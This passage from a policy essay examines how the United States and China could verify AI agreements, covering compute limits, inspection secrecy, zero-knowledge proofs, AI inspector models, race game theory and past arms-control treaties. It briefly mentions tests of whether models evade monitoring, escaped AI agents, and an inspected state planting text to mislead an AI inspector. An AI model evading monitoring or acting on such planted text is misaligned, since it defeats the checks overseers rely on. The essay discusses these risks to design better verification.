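A different measure could replace operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but showed that loss can mislead too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on a capability index, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Loss also leaves no trace outside the computer, so inspectors from a rival state would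 have to test the model itself.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. These address more directly what a rival government wants to know, but they all need far more access than counting chips does. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors would have to confirm they were testing the model the other side was using, and that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

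A limit on training would also fail to cover much of the intelligence recursion that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. That recursion would consist largely of running existing models, so a state could have an enormous number of them designing better algorithms before it began any training run above the agreed size. Cankaya's taps could detect this, because they record what goes into and comes out of models in ordinary use. But to recognise the research, the inspectors' software would have to examine its content, which may be an AI company's most valuable secret.

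## Why checking exposes secrets, and how far disclosure can be limited

Few AI companies would let a rival government's software read their research, even if all of it were harmless. Soviet missile factories and Saddam Hussein's palaces raised the same problem long before AI data centres existed. Harack is optimistic and wrote in April 2026 that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Political scientists who have studied older agreements are much more pessimistic.

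### How much a rival can safely see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, much as Fearon asked why they fight wars when a bargain would leave both better off. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits and save the money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspections reveal too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

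In one model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming as well. For an agreement to work, the watching state must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather use the information against its rival than keep the agreement.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the conditions interact. Suppose a builder gains 40 by cheating undetected and loses 60 if its rival catches it. If the chance of detection is t, the builder's expected gain from cheating is 40(1 − t) − 60t, or 40 − 100t, which is negative once t passes 40%. With only satellites and spies, the rival would catch a cheat 10% of the time, and attacking would leave it 20 worse off than peace. Access for inspectors improves detection but also makes an attack more effective. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 4 to the value of an attack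 if few other secrets lie near what inspectors check, and 10 if many do.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Builder's gain from cheating | Watcher's gain from attacking, few secrets nearby | Watcher's gain from attacking, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no access) | +30 | −20 | −20 |
| 30% | +10 | −12 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | −4 | +20 |
| 70% | −30 | +4 | +40 |

When few secrets are nearby, any chance of detection between 40% and 60% makes both cheating and attacking unprofitable. When there are many, attacking becomes profitable once access raises the chance of detection above 30%, which is too low to deter cheating, so no level of access prevents both. If better satellites raised the chance of detection to 50% without any access, the two sides could have an agreement in either case.

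Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether a side was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could keep looking until they were sure. The obstacle is that the inspecting side cannot commit to not using what else it learns. Their model leaves out false alarms. They say that a modest number would not change the results much, but that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common. This may matter more for AI than it did for missiles.

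### Palaces, empty cupboards and a missile factory

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The worst disputes were over Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

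Hendrycks and Khoja count a refusal of transparency as evidence of belligerence, but Iraq shows that this inference can be badly wrong when the inspected government has good reason to think inspectors are working for its enemies. Coe and Vaynman believe that enough inspectors could have satisfied Washington if Saddam had been able to admit them safely. Nobody can test that claim, and Iraq did plan to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

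A government may want to hide its weaknesses as much as its strengths. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers limited large warships instead, which spies and newspapers could count without anyone's permission. An honest chip count might also expose weakness. If it showed Washington that Chinese developers were desperately short of chips, Washington might conclude that tighter export controls would stop them from competing.

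The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere, at any time. Moscow refused, and Washington eventually decided it could not accept its own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. From 1986 American negotiators proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership meanwhile concluded that its generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments signed in 1987, accepting that inspections would miss some violations.

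### Silos, fermenters and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to predict which technologies states can limit. Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made, where it is located, and how fast it could be converted. Their second variable, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

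Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, counting some more than once as the technology changed, for a total of 29 cases. In five cases the technology was both hard to distinguish and widely integrated: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. They call this combination the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

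In the essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the same comparison to the data centres that train the largest models and finds that they fall between silos and biotechnology.

| | Missile silos | Biotechnology | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling military from civilian use | Easy by the early 1970s, when silos no longer looked like space launch sites | Hard, since one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons | The building is easy to find, but its work is hard to classify |
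| Other secrets within reach | Few outside the missile force | Commercial processes and defences against disease | Model designs, commercial products, intelligence and military work |
| Outcome | Limits in 1972 that satellites could check | A ban with no standing inspectorate | No agreement on limits |

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads, which made military sites hard to tell apart from civilian ones. Washington wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, but the change in the rockets is more interesting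 for AI, because governments can choose how to lay out their own sites.

Although nuclear reactors are hard to distinguish from weapons plants, many countries accept inspections of them, partly because reactors are separate from other military and industrial work. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack. Governments could similarly require the largest AI training runs to take place in buildings where no intelligence or military work is done. This would give up some of the flexibility that makes AI chips valuable, and the model itself would still be a secret.

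Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable difficulties, because any sign of military use will lie deep in a system's code. They suggest that governments instead regulate what states do with such technologies, even though a response would then come only after the damage. That would do little to reassure a government that fears one decisive breakthrough. Their forecast also goes beyond their evidence, because the 24 technologies they studied are all weapons or weapon platforms. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI.

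A limit on the size of training runs also avoids part of the problem because it applies to every large run, so inspectors need not decide which are military. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable idea from the interwar years, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. It would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A limit on AI training would do less harm, but it would still affect companies.

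### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven.

Neither figure, three or seven inspections a year, came from seismology. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and that ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test, three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and seven a 53% chance. With a single secret test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious tremors first. But a president could not calculate whether 27% was enough, because that depended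 on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how Moscow would react to being caught.

The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The ban they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which politicians decide what counts as adequate and sometimes use real technical doubts to get the answer they want. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught, and both sides had some evidence.

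Supporters and opponents of an AI agreement would both have plenty of accurate evidence to quote. In the power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues, the theoretical limit on hidden work was nearly three times the most they managed to hide on real chips. An American senator who opposed the agreement would cite the theoretical limit, and one who supported it would cite the result from real chips.

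### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

Daley mainly argues that in AI these problems make each other worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance and allow monitoring, without limiting what either may build. Both countries want to avoid surprises. A jointly run office would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

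Suppose Beijing reports every month on the use of its largest sites. American analysts combine the reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the leading Chinese company trains its new models. Beijing finds out and switches to quarterly reports. Members of Congress object that three months is long enough to train a model in secret, and demand weekly reports and more visits. Beijing takes the demand as proof that the monitoring was for spying all along, and restricts it further.

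Better AI does not end this loop, because it helps Washington both find a hidden training run and infer more from reports that Beijing thought harmless. Beijing also has to worry about what future AI could extract from data it hands over today.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that argue a case before a judge, defines one measure of this leakage. It is I(Q; V | X), the information that everything the verifier sees (V) gives about a hidden fact (Q), beyond what the verifier could already tell from the question (X). Suppose Q is whether a company will start its most important training run this month. If an analyst starts at even odds, and the compliance reports always move the estimate to 90% yes or 90% no, the reports disclose about 0.53 of a bit out of a possible 1. The measure counts what the verifier could work out, whether or not anyone does, and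 even entirely truthful reports can score badly on it.

As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The claim about compliance should be separable from everything else in the channel, and the inspected state should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still a conjecture that anyone can do this for AI data centres against a hostile state.

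His essay explains why the loop might occur but does not show how strong it would be. In the missile negotiations of the 1980s the opposite happened, and smaller demands made it easier to agree. Those talks took seven years, though, and the missiles hardly changed in that time.

### Limited visits and outside monitors

The oldest way to protect secrets is managed access, in which the inspected state restricts where visitors go, how long they stay and what they may look at. Vaynman and Volpe note that inspectors under the Korean armistice could count weapons only at named ports, that the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the time and place of visits, and that inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period. At an AI site, the host could cover screens and cabling while inspectors counted chips. Managed access is less useful when the fact inspectors came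 to check is itself secret, such as the number of chips.

A neutral monitor could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would eliminate the trade-off if both sides trusted the monitor. The United Nations commission that inspected Iraq was supposed to be such a monitor, but the CIA reportedly penetrated it.

Even without a hostile government, the monitor's audience may see little of the evidence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

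METR is not Anthropic's rival, and it saw the evidence. Other readers have to take its word. An official in Beijing can learn from the published version that an American company is accelerating, but most of what an outsider would need to judge why is redacted. Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply more strongly to a Chinese inspector.

### Proving one fact and nothing else

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty had to tell two Soviet missiles apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. The inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons coming from a missile, which was enough to identify its type.

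Physicists have since tried to reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and in 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tested a physical version meant to show that an object matches a nuclear warhead both sides accept as genuine. The host secretly loads each detector in a set with a starting count, then fires neutrons through the object at the detectors. If a genuine warhead would add 300 to one detector and 700 to another, the host starts them at 700 and 300, so a genuine warhead brings both to 1,000. An even reading shows that the object matches without revealing its shape, while a fake produces an uneven reading.

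The host could cheat by choosing the detectors' starting counts to suit a fake. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set of detectors goes with the object and which with the genuine warhead, so the trick has a 50% chance of failing in each round. Over five rounds, the inspectors would have about a 97% chance of catching it. The Princeton group used blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads, and researchers at MIT tested a related method on mock warheads in 2018.

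The method needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which works because warheads of one type are all alike, but there is no standard harmless data centre to compare others with. A digital proof would instead have to show that a particular computation followed the agreed rules. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a prototype that proves facts about the training of language models. A proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check, but the inputs were synthetic numbers, and a frontier training run lasts weeks on thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an earlier researcher's judgement that such proofs are too inefficient at that scale. Cankaya keeps them as a fallback for the MIRI design, if they mature.

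Zero-knowledge checking also has a limit that faster computers won't remove. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that it is impossible in general when the answer depends on an outside judgement or experiment. For example, a drug company may want to show a partner that its secret molecule passes a set of laboratory tests, but the partner cannot order the tests without learning what the molecule is. The proof treats the outside answers as random, so the secret may be easier to protect in some real tests.

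Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round this. If the laboratory signs each result cryptographically, the company can prove that it holds genuine passes for some molecule without saying which. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only true results. A proof could also show that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations, since that can be checked by arithmetic on records, if the records were complete. But showing that a model cannot help to design weapons depends on expert testers, so it would again need a neutral monitor.

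### Secure rooms and AI inspectors

The monitor could be a machine in a sealed room, like the isolated computers in Cankaya's design. In a version of the paper posted online, Cankaya says both sides would only need to trust simple analogue components, which inspectors can examine.

An alternative is to rely on secure chips. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or sealed off so that even the firm running the computer cannot read it. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), Microsoft offers it for AI models, and OpenAI has a system that reviews private conversations for safety and passes on only predefined signals. This is close to what a verification channel would need, but customers mostly want protection from a careless or inquisitive provider rather than a rival state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may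 not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A short verdict limits how much an inspection can disclose. One yes-or-no answer a week carries at most 52 bits a year, about as much as six letters of ordinary text, so nobody could steal a model that way. The answers could still reveal something important if the inspecting side chose its questions cleverly. The two governments would need to agree in advance on the questions, and perhaps on the time of each answer, since a slow reply can also reveal information.

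Fixed questions are hard to write for matters that need judgement, such as whether a project amounts to an AI designing its successor. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) proposes using an AI model as the neutral party. The model would read the private material, release only a restricted answer and keep no memory of the rest, which no human inspector can promise. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a working version, in which a language model inside secure hardware examines files, answers true-or-false questions and signs the results. Its running example is checking whether a scientific paper's code and data support its claims.

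Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on which model does the inspecting. Neither would accept one that the other had built, and if each supplied its own and a verdict required both models to agree, either side could block it. *Agentic Witnessing* includes the option of sending requests to outside models such as GPT or Gemini for harder questions, which would be unacceptable here. The inspected side also controls the files, so it could plant text designed to mislead the model. A model that writes explanations can leak secrets through its choice of true statements, so the inspected side would be safer if the model gave only a verdict, though a wrong verdict would then be harder to challenge.

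Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thinks it shows that researchers can do this in principle, though not across a whole agreement with a hostile state. The other remedies are at very different stages of development.

| Remedy | What people have tried it on | What remains untried |
|---|---|---|
| Limited visits | Missiles, conventional weapons and nuclear plants, under treaties | Counting AI chips for a rival state |
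| One-fact sensor | Soviet missiles, under the 1987 treaty | Any comparable test of a data centre |
| Physical zero-knowledge proof | Metal blocks and mock warheads in laboratories | Real warheads in an inspection |
| Digital proof of training | A prototype with synthetic inputs | A frontier training run |
| Secure hardware with fixed outputs | Commercial AI services | Attack by a state that owns the building |
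| AI inspector | Materials behind scientific papers | Files that a hostile government prepared |

Only the top two have worked between enemies, and both dealt with physical objects that stayed much the same for years.

Daley wants specialists from both countries to test these tools before their governments settle on positions, measuring what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it produces a result. The tests would use agreed assumptions about the cheat and publish the conclusions but not the methods, which could help a country evade detection. As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ideas later used in the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. AI verification would be needed sooner, so Daley suggests beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. A small data centre full of invented secrets would be a sensible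 first test site, because each government could let the other's best people try to steal them.

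## How competition weakens a verification channel

Specialists could spend years perfecting inspection tools that neither government agrees to use. A government that expects to win the race may not want a rival watching it, and one that expects to lose may prefer to catch up in private. Even after joining a verification channel, either could mislead the other or stop answering.

### When racing beats restraint

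*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single choice for each of two countries, which can develop AGI steadily or at an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

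A country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first, whatever its rival does. Accelerating adds the cost c only if the rival was holding steady, because a racing rival has already imposed that cost on both countries. If, for example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

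| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 5 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Steady | 71 | 46 |
| Steady | Accelerated | 39 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 55 | 30 |

When c is 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds steady (71 against 60) or races (55 against 39), so both race and end up with 55 instead of 60. When c is 30, each country does better by matching its rival, holding steady if the rival does and racing if the rival races. This is a coordination game, like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and the countries can remain in a state where both hold steady or one where both race.

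A channel helps most in the coordination game. With these numbers, a country should hold steady if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing so is above 16/30, or 53%, so a check that raised its confidence from 40% to 70% would change its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing however confident it is that its rival is holding steady. A higher estimate of c could change that, and an incident line might help raise the estimate if repeated reports of escaped agents persuaded both governments that racing was more dangerous than they had thought.

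Abraham and colleagues also study a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. In one version, if either country accelerates, both race from the next round on, so cheating brings only a one-round head start. Suppose both countries earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime, whatever their pace. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is less than c divided by the value of the better chance. With the lower cost, this limit is 5/16, or about 31%.

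A round in effect lasts as long as a check takes. If AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in any given month, a cheat facing monthly checks has a 4% chance of reaching it unnoticed, and restraint is the better strategy. With annual checks that chance rises to 39%, and cheating becomes the better strategy. If the monthly chance of AGI passed 31%, even monthly checks would be too slow to deter cheating. A channel is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems far off, when governments feel the least need for one.

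*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, adds sabotage. In its simplest model, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

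Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support restraint, while Root finds that it makes matters worse. This may be because the countries in the first study can only race, so a country that waits a round to see what its rival does risks only falling slightly behind. Waiting is more dangerous if the rival can also attack. In both studies, a large shared danger makes cooperation possible, but a model cannot show how much danger Trump or Xi sees.

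### Why the leader gains less from a warning

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of two identical countries is a limitation. The United States is ahead of China in AI. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop the race and so have no reason to share Sacks's view of it. They reach a similar figure, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

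Suppose each country promises to tell the other when one of its models can break into well-defended networks without human help. If the United States had a six-month lead, its notice would reach Beijing half a year before any Chinese model could do this. Chinese officials could use the time to repair their networks, and Chinese developers would learn that the goal was achievable. Washington would receive the Chinese notice after American agencies had already had six months to study the same ability. Even if the two notices had the same wording, the American one would be much more useful to its recipient, and the difference grows with the lead.

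The leader still gets some benefit from exchanging notices. Its early notice may calm a follower considering sabotage, and the follower's notice is valuable if the leader has misjudged the gap, as Washington did before DeepSeek released R1. Warnings about accidents are more evenly useful than warnings about progress, since an escaped AI agent can damage hospitals in either country, whoever is ahead.

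Beijing, by contrast, would have more reason to object to limits on development, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries stopped. In principle, the United States could share more information in exchange for China accepting limits, but both governments have publicly rejected calls to slow down.

### What the two governments say about slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down together and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. He also called the industry's warnings a hoax. Sacks said that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and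 that Amodei's proposal would use regulation to protect established companies from newer rivals.

In November Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, gave a more defensive reason why American laboratories had to keep their lead. He saw it as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, The Straits Times reported. Trump has also softened his language a little. At the Shenzhen summit he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it", according to VOA.

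Beijing objected to the slowdown in different terms. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The state-backed Global Times was more direct, saying in an editorial quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* that Amodei's true aim was to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials do acknowledge the dangers, though. Mint also reports that Beijing's cyberspace regulator had updated its AI safety framework, in which it warns of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and stresses the need to monitor whether AI might outgrow human control.

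In the RAND model's terms, Trump's statements imply a low c and a large benefit from coming first, which together create a prisoner's dilemma. The Global Times objects to who would benefit from a slowdown. Neither objection applies to an accident notice, which may be why the two governments could agree on an incident line less than two weeks after both rejected a slowdown. Public statements are also bargaining positions, so either leader may be more worried than he admits.

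### Silence, lies, targeting and delay

A country gives up little by joining a channel if it can choose when to take part. In 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on strategic stability (avoiding nuclear war) in response to American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, a Chinese spokesperson said Washington had to respect China's core interests before talks could resume. Russia stopped sending data under New START in 2023 and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of nuclear signalling meant to limit Western help for Kyiv.

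A government can use silence as leverage only against a rival that wants the information, so the more worried side has the weaker position. In AI, that could be either country, depending on which is ahead and which has just had an accident.

A government can also use a channel to lie. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, carried private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys. Before the missile crisis he passed on assurances that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States. Bolshakov had probably not been told the truth himself, and his sincerity would have made the message more convincing. The lie gained Moscow a few weeks, but the Kennedys had little further use for Bolshakov after the missiles came to light, and Moscow lost a channel it needed during the crisis.

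Selective honesty is harder to punish than breaking an agreement. The Kremlin said in May 2026 that it had given advance notice of a test of its Sarmat nuclear missile (Teslova, 2026, *Kremlin hails Sarmat missile test as 'important event' for Russian security*). But Russia gave no notice of its tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, according to Шульга's report for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*. Analysts counted at least 13 of these tests between 2017 and 2019. The 1988 agreement under which Moscow announces launches covers only ballistic missiles, so Russia could keep silent about Burevestnik without breaking it. A government that promised to report large training runs could similarly say nothing about a dangerous model trained with less compute.

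The evidence that governments use inspections to choose targets is mixed. When Russia suspended New START, Putin and the foreign ministry argued that inspections could help Ukraine attack the Russian bases that inspectors visited, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Ukrainian drones had hit a Russian bomber base in December 2022, but there is no public evidence that inspections helped, and no inspections had taken place since the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The evidence from Iraq is stronger. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi security organisations that UN inspectors had been investigating, and press reports soon afterwards said intelligence from the inspections had helped select the targets.

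A government can use talks to gain time for the work they are meant to restrain. Hassan Rouhani led Iran's nuclear negotiations with Britain, France and Germany from 2003 to 2005. He told a closed meeting of Iranian officials that Iran was installing equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan while the talks went on in Tehran, and that the calm had allowed it to finish. That took many months, but an AI developer could complete a training run in the two months between the September summit and the date set for the next AI dialogue.

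### Companies, host countries and fast attacks

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies are building the most advanced AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who also warned that AI changes while diplomats are still negotiating. A company competing for customers may care little about how Beijing sees its work. Trump's June 2026 order on AI cybersecurity was "largely toothless", according to *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* in The Straits Times, so Washington might have to vouch for laboratories it does not closely oversee.

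Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as higher prices on government contracts and the risk of exclusion from large markets if they stayed out. A cartel fits the industry better than a treaty between two governments. But its standards would only show whether a system is military, and a government may be just as afraid of a civilian company whose model can suddenly do something no other can.

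Some of the relevant chips are outside both the United States and China. Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, so a channel between Washington and Beijing would need a rule for cases such as a Chinese training run on American chips in Malaysia. Beijing might know about the run but be unable to admit inspectors, while the Malaysian government could admit them without knowing what the customer was computing. A rule requiring the customer's government to declare the run and the host's government to grant access would solve both problems, if the host agreed.

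Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think a deal between the two powers alone would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Their draft agreement is therefore meant to cover nearly every state. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A limit this low would apply to universities and small companies in dozens of countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

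Software attacks could also happen faster than governments can talk to each other. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. He worries that commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the AI recommended.

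If an attack spreads in minutes and officials need hours to agree on a message, the first response has to come from the people running the networks. The two governments could agree in advance on defensive steps that neither would treat as hostile, such as blocking traffic from an agent's servers or disconnecting an infected data centre. A message that arrived hours later would be too late to stop the attack, but it could still affect whether the victim retaliated.

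### Who judges a breach, and what happens next

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of being caught would not deter a government that expected to escape the consequences. A verification channel has the same problem if its members agree on how to detect a violation but not on how to respond to one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, decide how to respond to violations. The responses include sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports, and the coalition could disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. This might work against a third country. If Washington accused Beijing, however, the council's two founding members would be on opposite sides, and each would rely on its own intelligence. A technical panel with members from other countries could at least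 publish a finding, though neither power would be likely to let it order a penalty.

Washington's reply to Russia in 2023 was one sort of graduated response. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the United States withheld its twice-yearly data, its notices about the status and location of its nuclear forces, and measurements from missile tests, and it suspended inspections. It kept to the treaty's limits. The response was proportionate and easy to reverse, but it left both sides knowing less. Copying a violation makes sense when the other side has deployed extra missiles, but when it has withheld information, doing the same further damages the channel. Penalties for withholding information would work better if they came from another area, such as trade.

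The punishment in RAND's repeated game is harsher, because a single violation makes both countries race permanently. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". It deters cheating well in theory, but a mistaken accusation would also set it off. If both countries were honest and each underwent a monthly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have only a 29% chance of getting through a year without one (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29).

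A workable sequence would start with an explanation and a second check, which an honest government could easily accept. If doubts remained, the accused could halt the run while specialists from both sides examined it. A two-week halt would cost a commercial developer some money, but a government hoping to finish before anyone could respond would lose much more. Suspended chip licences or sanctions could follow, and ending the agreement would be the last step.

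Without such steps, a frightened government that receives an alarm has few options between protest and the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. If the channel confirmed a rival's bid for dominance but provided no other way to respond, it would give supporters of sabotage their evidence. Officials might also be tempted to ignore a real alarm to avoid choosing between protest and sabotage.

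### How the older agreements ended

Most of the American and Russian verification that once seemed permanent has gone.

| Agreement | What it provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987) | The destruction of 2,692 missiles, with inspections until 2001 | Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019 |
| Open Skies (in force from 2002) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members stayed |
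| New START (in force from 2011) | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons, with data, notices and inspections | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Launch notification agreement (1988) | Advance notice of ballistic missile launches | Russia said it was still giving notice in May 2026 |

The serious accusation under the missile treaty came thirteen years after the inspections had ended. Officials could no longer visit the factories to settle it and had only the treaty's commission. Washington also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which was building the same kinds of missile.

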